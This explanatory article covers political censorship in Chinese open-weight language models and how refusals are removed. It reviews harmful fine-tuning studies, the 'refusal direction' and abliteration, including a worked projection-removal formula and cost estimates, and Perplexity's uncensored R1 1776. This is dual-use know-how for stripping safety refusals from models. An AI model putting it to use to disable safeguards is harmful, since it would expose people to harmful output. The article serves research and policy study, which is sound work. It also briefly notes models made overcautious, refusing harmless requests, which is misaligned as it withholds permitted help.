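# Removing built-in censorship and refusals from Chinese open-weight AI models

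## What Chinese developers build into an open-weight model

Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, make several of the strongest language models that anyone can download. They train their models to avoid topics that are politically sensitive in China, or to answer in line with the official position. Like developers elsewhere, they also train the models to refuse some requests when answering could help someone cause harm. Anyone who downloads such a model can alter it, and companies, researchers and hobbyists have published copies that no longer censor or refuse. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to answer political questions.

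Perplexity published both models' answers to a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek-R1 replied that Taiwan "has been an integral part of China since ancient times", declined to comment on share prices, and predicted progress towards peaceful reunification under the Party's leadership. R1 1776 answered that the shares would almost certainly fall sharply. Its answer cited TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and described the likely effects of a blockade, Chinese export bans and damage to the factories. Perplexity chose this example to promote its own model, so it illustrates the difference between the models but doesn't show how often that difference occurs.

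### Weights, training and filters

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to predict the next fragment of a text. R1 has 671 billion weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and after each prediction adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next fragment more probable. The model learns facts, languages and writing styles this way, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant by adjusting the same weights again, first on written examples of questions with good answers, and then usually by having the model produce many answers and reinforcing the ones that score well.

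Most refusals come from post-training. If the training examples pair a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings with an apology, or if frank answers receive low scores, the weights change until the model apologises in response to that question and similar ones. The model file contains no list of banned topics that a user could delete. Pretraining also shapes the model's answers, because the developer chooses which texts to leave out and some of the remaining texts come from state media.

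An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes this file. Users can then run the model on their own computers, study it and modify it, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of Chinese developers. But the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, as the China technology scholar Graham Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Smaller models run on a single good graphics card.

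A company that offers a model through a website or app can use separate software to scan users' messages for keywords before the model receives them, or to block the model's draft answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), encountered such checks by hand. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, certain questions triggered a message suggesting a change of topic, and the whole conversation then disappeared from the user's history. These filters are not part of the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model gets everything training put into the weights but not the host's filters.

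There is fairly direct evidence that the downloaded weights themselves contain political censorship. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of different developers' models and isolated a pattern in a DeepSeek-R1 model, and another in a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, that it labelled "Chinese government alignment". It then measured how far the pattern drives the answers, using 30 neutral questions written for the purpose on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. A filter outside the model could not produce such a pattern inside it. Perplexity's decision to retrain R1 also suggests that the censorship is in the weights, since retraining them would have been pointless if only DeepSeek's servers censored answers.

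*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits less well. It tested R1 and a set of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. R1's answers diverged from the others in all ten categories, but answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable. If both ran the same weights, the difference came from something outside the weights, perhaps a filter, a hidden instruction or a setting. Any test of a hosted model therefore tests the model and its host together, and several of the measurements below have that weakness.

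### Refusal, state-aligned answers and missing knowledge

The word "censorship" covers at least three different things a model can do, and removing one of them need not touch the others.

The most obvious form of censorship is explicit refusal. When asked about a sensitive subject, the Chinese model ChatGLM would reply, "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information." The user can tell that the model is withholding information and can look elsewhere.

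A state-aligned answer reads as a normal, fluent reply, with no such warning, but it repeats the official Chinese position or leaves out what contradicts it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from models that describe images. One called a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing a "military parade", and another described a detention facility as a vocational training centre. In the same study, a search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of explicit refusals but only 4.6% of state-aligned answers. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found enough deflection, omission and official narrative in the replies of recent Chinese models that it replaced phrase matching with an LLM judge, a second language model that classifies each answer.

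Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also repeat the official line in that reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, in Chinese and in English. All six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek's R1 scored zero in both languages, and its reasoning included a reminder to convey "the core position of the One China principle". DeepSeek's earlier chat model scored five out of ten in Chinese. The paper infers that better reasoning comes with more thorough censorship, but a comparison of two models on ten questions is weak evidence for that.

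Missing knowledge is harder to recognise. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Post-training might have taught the model to avoid the name. The name might equally have been so rare in the pretraining data that the model guessed, and Pan and Xu accept that sparse data can cause hallucinations of this kind. The difference matters for undoing the censorship, because removing a refusal can uncover only what the model has learned.

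Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* reports that R1, under altered conditions, recalled details of the Tiananmen events that it normally withholds, so the model has at least some of this knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models to test methods of drawing out knowledge that a model has but does not state. Small models may lack the knowledge altogether. Yang and colleagues found that 84.7% of all answers in their tests missed or garbled some expected fact, mostly by omission. The two non-Chinese models did slightly worse on this count than the seven Chinese ones, so an omission by itself is poor evidence of censorship.

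A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons, using the same kind of examples and scoring. The resulting refusals can look just like political ones. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist with organised manipulation of public opinion, had to distinguish caution about manipulation from avoidance of politics when Chinese models declined to help. It compared how often each model complied when the claim was harmless and when it was critical of China but common in mainstream Western reporting, and found that part of the Chinese models' apparent caution was political censorship. Compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points for ten of the nineteen models, but it fell from 96% to 18% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 55 points for the larger V4 Pro. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it rose from 70% to 83%.

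### What Chinese law requires

The legal basis for the political part is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The clause names no events or people, so companies have to decide for themselves which questions about 1989 or Xinjiang it covers. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop the output and correct the problem through measures such as further training, which builds the restrictions into the model's weights rather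 than a separate filter.

The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) turns these general duties into tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and it came into force in November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with subversion and harm to the national image, and requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers contain none of them. This threshold applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer cannot meet it with a keyword filter alone. Developers must also filter their training data, and the standard suggests further training (fine-tuning) on a small, chosen set of safety examples. Service providers must separately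 screen users' messages with keywords and classifiers.

The standard allows a model to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously solicit illegal content, and requires it to answer everything else. Its reference test includes at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second group covers subjects such as China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". This gives developers good reason to train models to give acceptable answers instead of refusing. It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the standard. Its American translators doubt that the more stringent parts are enforceable, given the pace of competition among Chinese AI companies.

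Article 2 applies the Measures only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. This is narrower than Pan and Xu's description of the Measures as requiring government approval of all Chinese language models before release. A company that only put weights on a foreign website and served nobody on the mainland would seem to fall outside the Measures, though other Chinese laws might still apply to it. A person abroad who downloads the weights and changes them would also seem to fall outside the Measures. Article 20 does let regulators take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

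The copies that foreigners download probably carry the censorship because the large Chinese developers also serve mainland users, and a separate uncensored model for export would cost money and invite political trouble at home. Beijing has not restricted open releases. Webster thinks officials do not see them as a political threat, mainly because surveillance of China's internet would expose anyone who used a model to organise dissent, and partly because the weights come with "some degree of political discipline" built in. An altered copy lacks that discipline, but it would still have to operate on the same monitored internet.

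### Measuring the political censorship

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University made the most careful count of political refusals, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The four Chinese models were 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The others were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama2, and an "uncensored" derivative of Llama2. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. With few exceptions, Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human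 readers more than 90% of the time.

The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. It gives a range where Pan and Xu ran a model at more than one randomness setting. An answer is "completely inaccurate" if it fails to convey the key parts of the correct answer. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of that measure because those models sometimes replied in English.

| Model | Refused | Average length (characters) | Length without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
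|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 172 | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 265–279 | 386–425 | 21–23% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 180–184 | 244–251 | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 422 | 447 | 9% |
| Llama2-uncensored | 3% | 319 | 328 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 377–387 | 382–390 | 10–11% |
| Llama2 | 1% | 315 | 318 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 513–518 | 513–518 | 6–7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 965–998 | 965–998 | 8% |

The gap in refusals is large and hard to dispute. The evidence for differences in answer length and accuracy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Chinese models give shorter answers on average, but much of the difference comes from short refusals. With refusals excluded, DeepSeek wrote about as much as GPT-4 and more than Llama2, and GPT-4o's long answers account for much of the remaining difference. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were clearly less accurate than GPT-3.5. BaiChuan was wrong less often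 than GPT-4, possibly because it refused six questions in ten.

BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. Like the other Chinese models, it refused least on historical events and on Chinese leaders and their policies. Some refusals were odd. For example, DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu tentatively attribute this to nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

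Pan and Xu also tested explanations for the gap other than regulation. If Chinese models refuse because their Chinese training text contains little on these subjects, they should refuse more in Chinese than in English. They did, as did the non-Chinese models, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. (Ernie Bot was not tested in English.) Another possibility is that Chinese developers have weaker technology, or customers with different wishes. To test this, Pan and Xu separately analyzed 30 less sensitive questions about subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On these, the gap in refusals shrank considerably, and answer lengths were similar except for GPT-4o's. DeepSeek wrote about 600 characters per answer, more than GPT-3.5.

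This control is good evidence against general incompetence. It is weaker evidence against gaps in training data, because Pan and Xu checked their choice of less sensitive topics by searching for them on Baidu, the censored Chinese search engine. A Chinese model will have been trained on plenty of text about any topic that Baidu covers well. Pan and Xu also counted "I do not know" as a refusal, so some refusals may have reflected real ignorance.

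Pan and Xu acknowledge most of the study's limits. They observed models at particular moments and did not vary the regulation, so they do not claim to have shown that it causes the censorship. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused far less than the rest. That fits a regulatory explanation, but the model's academic origins might also account for it. They did not vary the wording of questions, and one question called the artist Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist", which may have prompted refusals. They reached the models through programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. A developer's interface can also have its own filters, and the study does not separate refusals caused by those filters from refusals caused by an open-weight model's weights.

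The study is also limited by its age, since Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, before the Measures were final, and three of their four Chinese models date from that year. DeepSeek V4's drop on China-critical claims in *InfoOps Bench* suggests that heavy avoidance persists in some 2026 models, but refusals may no longer be the best thing to count. Yang and colleagues tested four successive generations of Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen models that accept images, with about 2,400 answers from each. Explicit refusals went from 9.0% in the oldest generation to 5.4%, 2.0% and 4.6% in the later ones, while state-aligned answers rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0%.

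The generations differ somewhat in size, and the newest also differs in design, so the trend doesn't only reflect changes in how Alibaba trains its models. Deciding which answers are state-aligned also takes judgement, and three human experts agreed only modestly. The LLM judges used to produce these figures missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts had marked as state-aligned, so the true rates are probably higher than reported. If refusals were the only measure, the newest Qwen model would seem less censored than the oldest.

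## 2023 and 2024: refusals turn out to be easy to remove

The methods that people now use on Chinese models come from research on harm refusals, much of which began with an American model. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a family of open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued in its announcement that open release was safer because many outside developers could find faults and help fix them. Meta's staff and outside testers had attacked the chat models with hostile prompts, and Meta had used the results for further safety training. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that on one standard test the share of toxic output fell from about 25% for the largest pretrained model to 0.01% for its chat version. It also reported that the safety training sometimes made the models overcautious.

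These assurances applied to people who used the chat models unmodified. Meta's policy banned harmful uses, but such a ban is hard to enforce against someone running a model at home. Meta also published the pretrained weights, which had no safety training, and warned their users to be "particularly cautious". A determined person could therefore already get a Llama 2 that had never been trained to refuse, though it would not be a polished assistant. It was less clear whether the chat models' refusals would survive the customisation that Meta encouraged, or how hard they would be to remove deliberately.

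### A little fine-tuning

The answer came within three months, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave small amounts of further training to a Llama 2 chat model and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune on its own servers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, based on Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the worst rating on 1.8% of the requests before fine-tuning and on 91.8% after a brief and deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Llama 2 also lost most of its refusals, and both models remained capable at ordinary tasks.

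Fine-tuning with no bad intent also did damage, though less. After training on a popular set of harmless instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the worst rating on 31.8% of the requests, well above its starting level. Mixing some examples of refusals into the training data lowered the figure to about 20%, which was still worse than the original model. Qi and colleagues suggested that this may happen because new training overwrites some of the old safety training, or because training a model to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

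They also pointed out that testing a model before its release reveals little about a copy that someone fine-tunes afterwards. American legislators were then discussing licences that would depend on such tests. It is also unclear whether the original developer or the person who altered the copy, if either, is liable for harm it causes.

Other researchers got similar results at about the same time. One group removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper that reviews this work. Closed models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them, but a company can withdraw a fine-tuned model from its own servers, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, nevertheless concluded in 2024 that the evidence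 did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them later.

One explanation for why so little training can remove refusals is that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Jain and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). On this view, a safety-trained model can still do everything it could do before, and a little more training in the opposite direction can bring the old behaviour back.

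### The refusal direction

In June 2024, interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, gave a much more specific account of what safety training adds. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Six were Chinese: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen and two of 01.AI's Yi. The other seven were various sizes of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.

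A model represents each word or word fragment in a text as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. Arditi and colleagues recorded these numbers while the models processed harmful instructions, and again while they processed harmless ones. They then averaged each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, in the geometrical sense, from the typical numbers for harmless instructions to the typical numbers for harmful ones, which they called the refusal direction.

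Suppose a toy model's activity is a list of only two numbers, which average (2, 1) on harmless instructions and (5, 5) on harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction scaled to length 1 is r = (0.6, 0.8). A new request produces the activity x = (4, 7). The projection of x onto r measures how much of x lies along r, and is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8. The harmless average has a projection of 2 and the harmful average has one of 7, so the model will probably refuse the new request.

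To delete the direction, subtract 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) from x. This leaves (−0.8, 0.6), whose projection onto r is exactly zero. The general rule is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

and it gives a projection of zero for every request, harmful or not, so the rest of the network no longer receives the signal. The opposite experiment is to add the difference (3, 4) to the activity on a harmless request, which moves the harmless average (2, 1) exactly onto the harmful average (5, 5). In the toy model, deletion throws away half of all the information, because two numbers have only two independent directions. Real models have thousands, so losing one may cost very little.

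The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction, refusals dropped steeply and the models began to produce harmful text. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests as well. For example, a Gemma model that had listed the health benefits of yoga now replied that the information could be dangerous. These results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, because a pattern that merely accompanied refusal would not have these effects.

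Changing the activity of a running model is a form of steering and leaves the weights unchanged. But the deletion is simple arithmetic, and Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights can permanently produce exactly the same effect. The edit needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and they estimated that the computing would cost under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Hobbyists soon called it abliteration.

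The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. The table shows percentage scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
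| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was the only benchmark on which every model's score fell. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which Arditi and colleagues suspect are close to the subjects a model learns to refuse. They also acknowledge that multiple-choice scores are a rough measure of a chat model's coherence.

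Because a model can stop refusing without doing what the user asked, a second test used a classifier to check whether the answers fulfilled harmful requests. Edited Qwen models fulfilled about 80% of them. Edited Llama 2 models fulfilled between 61% and 80% without Meta's default instructions, which contain safety rules, but only 4% to 23% with them. The edit had evidently left some of Llama 2's safety behavior intact, and the default instructions were enough to trigger it.

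Arditi and colleagues described their paper as an existence proof. They did not claim to have found the best way to measure the direction, or to know what it represents. It might represent refusal itself, or a concept such as "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal. They also argued that publishing the result would not greatly change the risks of open release, because it was already widely known that fine-tuning could remove refusals.

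### Why refusal can be so compact

Chat models nearly always begin a refusal with one of a few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to Qi and colleagues' 2023 fine-tuning study, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of harmful requests. The pretrained version of the same model, which has no safety training, produced harmful output for 69% of requests. When the researchers started its answers with short phrases of this sort, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The pretrained model had already learned from human writing how to continue a refusal, so safety training needs to teach it little beyond the opening.

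A word-by-word comparison of the chat model with the pretrained one confirmed this. Their predictions differed greatly for the first few words of an answer to a harmful request and much less after that. Once several words of a harmful answer were in place, the chance that the chat models would continue it rose from near zero to more than half.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the way developers train models. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then break off to apologise, so the model never sees that kind of recovery. By the later stage, when the model's own answers are scored, it already opens with an apology, so it almost never starts a harmful answer and never receives a low score for continuing one. Changing the examples or their order can extend the effect of training beyond the opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports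 a training sequence that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly well past the opening words.

If refusing is largely a choice between "I cannot" and "Here is", one strong signal as the answer begins is enough to decide which. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied four open-weight models, including one from Alibaba, and found that their activity at the last position before the answer varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at positions inside the user's request.

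One of the four, OLMo-3, comes from a research institute that also publishes copies from earlier stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could see when each pattern appeared. He compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The patterns that represent moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, and post-training changed their direction only somewhat. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so most of it came from post-training. Deleting it cut OLMo-3's refusals from 25% of the test requests to zero and barely changed its moral judgements, though a model that starts with so few refusals is not a very demanding case.

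In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that pretrained models already refuse a fair number of requests, and that a refusal direction measured in a chat model also works in its pretrained version. That would mean post-training mostly strengthens existing refusal behavior, which is hard to reconcile completely with the finding that refusal is added late in training. But neither finding implies that refusal is deeply embedded in a model's other abilities, which would make it harder to remove.

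### One direction or several

Later work qualified Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training changed Llama 3 8B and found one dominant refusal direction and several weaker ones. Some of the weaker directions corresponded to recognisable features of a request, such as role-play or a hypothetical story, and could strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

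In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, instead of subtracting averages. They found cone-shaped regions of such directions. If two directions along a cone's edges both control refusal, so does every mixture of them. They also showed that directions at right angles need not be independent, since deleting one can alter the other in later layers. They still found several directions that were independent by a stricter standard that accounts for this.

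Deleting a direction found by their search reduced TruthfulQA accuracy too, but the drop was about 40% smaller, on average, than when deleting the difference between averages. So part of the loss in the 2024 results probably came from an imprecise measurement that included other things along with refusal.

Recognising harm is also a separate step from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which models complied with a request while still representing it internally as harmful. Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents, and these results help somewhat with that question. An edit can evidently stop a model from refusing without removing its internal representation of harm.

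Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, unclear questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing a model's activity along almost any of them made it refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. One direction made the model talk about being an AI, and another made it warn about illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core but differ in their details. Deleting the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

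This overlap could matter for political questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that "I don't know" and "I won't say" refusals also share a dominant direction, although the overlap is lopsided. Removing a model's refusal to discuss an event might therefore also weaken its tendency to admit ignorance. A model that had learned little about the event in pretraining would then be more likely to make something up.

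Work from the second half of 2026 suggests that some models have more backup mechanisms for refusal than others. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used small weight changes to add refusals rather than remove them. Two ways of choosing which weights to change picked sets that overlapped by only 3% to 6%, and both worked. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found a compact mechanism in each of four models that accounted for most or all of the effect of steering. Steering only the parts outside that mechanism worked just 2% and 3% of the time in two of the models, but 35% of the time in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Nobody has yet established whether the cause is the model's design, its training or something else.

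By late 2026, researchers agree that refusal has more internal structure than one direction, but that changing a single direction is often enough to switch most of it off. Most of the work correcting the single-direction account used models with fewer than 25 billion weights, however, and Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about much larger ones. Models that reason at length before answering may also work differently. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found that the written reasoning could lead the model into or out of a refusal, so the start of the answer doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers train refusal into several independent directions.

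### Qwen2 and political refusals

Arditi and colleagues had studied refusals of harmful requests. In June 2024, within days of Alibaba's release of Qwen2, the developer Leonard Lin tried their idea on political censorship. He trained Japanese-language models and wanted to know whether Qwen2 would be a good base for them. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Lin, 2024) describes a weekend's work on the 7-billion-weight version. It is an informal study by one person, but it raised most of the problems that later, larger projects had to deal with.

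Lin collected about 95 questions that Qwen2 reliably refused in English, on subjects such as the Tiananmen killings, the Uyghurs and ways around internet censorship. When he asked them in Chinese translation, the model refused over 80% fewer of them, but it was not more open. It always refused a question about the detention camps in Xinjiang in English, while in Chinese it called reports of the camps a complete lie spread by people who wanted to hold back China's development. Other Chinese answers lectured the user about obeying the law.

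The 80% figure needs some care because Lin chose questions that had been refused in English, so the rate in Chinese could only be the same or lower. Pan and Xu, who chose their questions without looking at any model's answers, found slightly more refusals in Chinese than in English. Later evidence gives more support to Lin's observation about the form of the answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that 23% of their political answers in Chinese deflected the question without refusing outright, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

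The wording of a question also mattered, as Willison (2024) noted in *9th June 2024*, an entry on his technology blog. A question about the "political status" of Taiwan got the reply that Taiwan had never been a country, but a request to "tell me about Taiwan" got a fairly ordinary description of an island that had governed itself since 1949. Even the same question could get different answers. Lin asked three times in English what was happening to the Uyghurs, and got two versions of the government's position and one refusal.

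He then made an abliterated copy. His project page, *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, credits the word "abliterated" to a developer known as FailSpy. The copy refused about 20% of the questions, down from nearly all of them, and its overall score on general tests fell only from 0.435 to 0.429. So a technique from research on harmful requests also worked on political ones, at least in this small model. Lin did not report whether the copy still refused harmful requests, which later work on steering treated as a separate goal.

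But the altered model mostly replaced its refusals with the answers Qwen2 had already been giving in Chinese. When asked in English about the camps in Xinjiang, it now called them a complete lie too. Lin doubted that this was better than a refusal. The result makes sense if the refusal direction controls only whether the model answers. Alibaba's training had also shaped the content of its answers, and the edit didn't change that.

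Some of the false answers may instead have come from gaps in the models' training. Lin asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. The original Qwen2 refused to answer in English, and in Chinese it gave a story about a woman in the 1930s who resisted an arranged marriage. Anthropic's Claude, which Lin used to assess the reply, interpreted it as a sign that someone had altered the model's knowledge to hide the case. But the model may just have lacked information about the case, as may also have happened with Pan and Xu's question about Liu Xiaobo.

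Lin also tried a model that other developers had trained from Qwen2's pretrained weights, without Alibaba's post-training. It seemed to have little or none of the political slant, which suggests that most of the slant came from post-training, though he didn't test this systematically. He called the project a one-off. His suggestions for anyone continuing it included using an LLM judge to check answers for misinformation as well as refusals, and he wrote that correcting the answers would probably require further training.

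## 2025: companies release versions of DeepSeek-R1 without the censorship

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it came close to OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini at a much lower cost. American chip shares fell sharply, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day, the largest such loss in US corporate history, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, other companies could run R1 on their own servers and sell services built on it.

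The political training got in the way of some of those services. Perplexity's product answers questions about news, markets and almost anything else. Its engineers, quoted by eWeek, wrote that they were "not able to make use of R1's powerful reasoning capabilities" until they had dealt with the bias and censorship. The problem also spoils answers on other subjects that touch on China, as Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* pointed out with the question about Nvidia's share price. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, listed plainer examples, including "Who is Xi Jinping?" and "What is China's form of government?"

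Many people first used R1 through DeepSeek's own app, where the censorship was obvious. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes the app deleting answers it had already written, which is done by a filter outside the model's weights. Chinese internet companies had long experience with such checks. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) places language models in a history of censorship that includes the national firewall and the messaging services TOM-Skype and WeChat. One user who ran R1 locally, without DeepSeek's filter, found that the model still changed the subject and repeated official positions.

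This is hard to reconcile with the audit in which a copy of R1 on Amazon's servers answered questions about China much as Western models did. *Relative Bias* (2025), which reports what seems to be the same experiment, says the R1 that diverged was the one on DeepSeek's own website, so DeepSeek's filters may explain part of the gap. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that its comparison models were mostly Western and that other models might have given a different result, though that can't explain why R1 answered differently on the two hosts. But when Perplexity and Microsoft tested R1 before retraining it, they found censorship on about 85% and 69% of their test questions, respectively. Both companies picked subjects that they already knew R1 avoided, so the figures don't show how often it would censor its answer to an ordinary political question. Still, the companies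 probably ran the weights themselves, and if so, much of the censorship was in the weights.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek-R1, under a licence that allows commercial use. Human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese authorities censor. Perplexity then used these topics to build a multilingual classifier, a program that estimates whether a text concerns one of them.

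The company then ran the classifier over questions from its own users and kept those flagged with high confidence. It used only questions from people who had agreed to let Perplexity train on them and removed any that contained personal information, which left about 40,000 prompts. An advantage of these prompts was that they came from people who wanted an answer, rather than from researchers writing variations. But the classifier selected prompts by subject, and Perplexity didn't mention checking whether R1 had actually censored each one in the steps it published. (The Decoder says the prompts had triggered censored responses, which goes further than the steps Neowin reproduces.) Any subject missing from the experts' list would also be missing from the training data, unless the classifier happened to pick it up.

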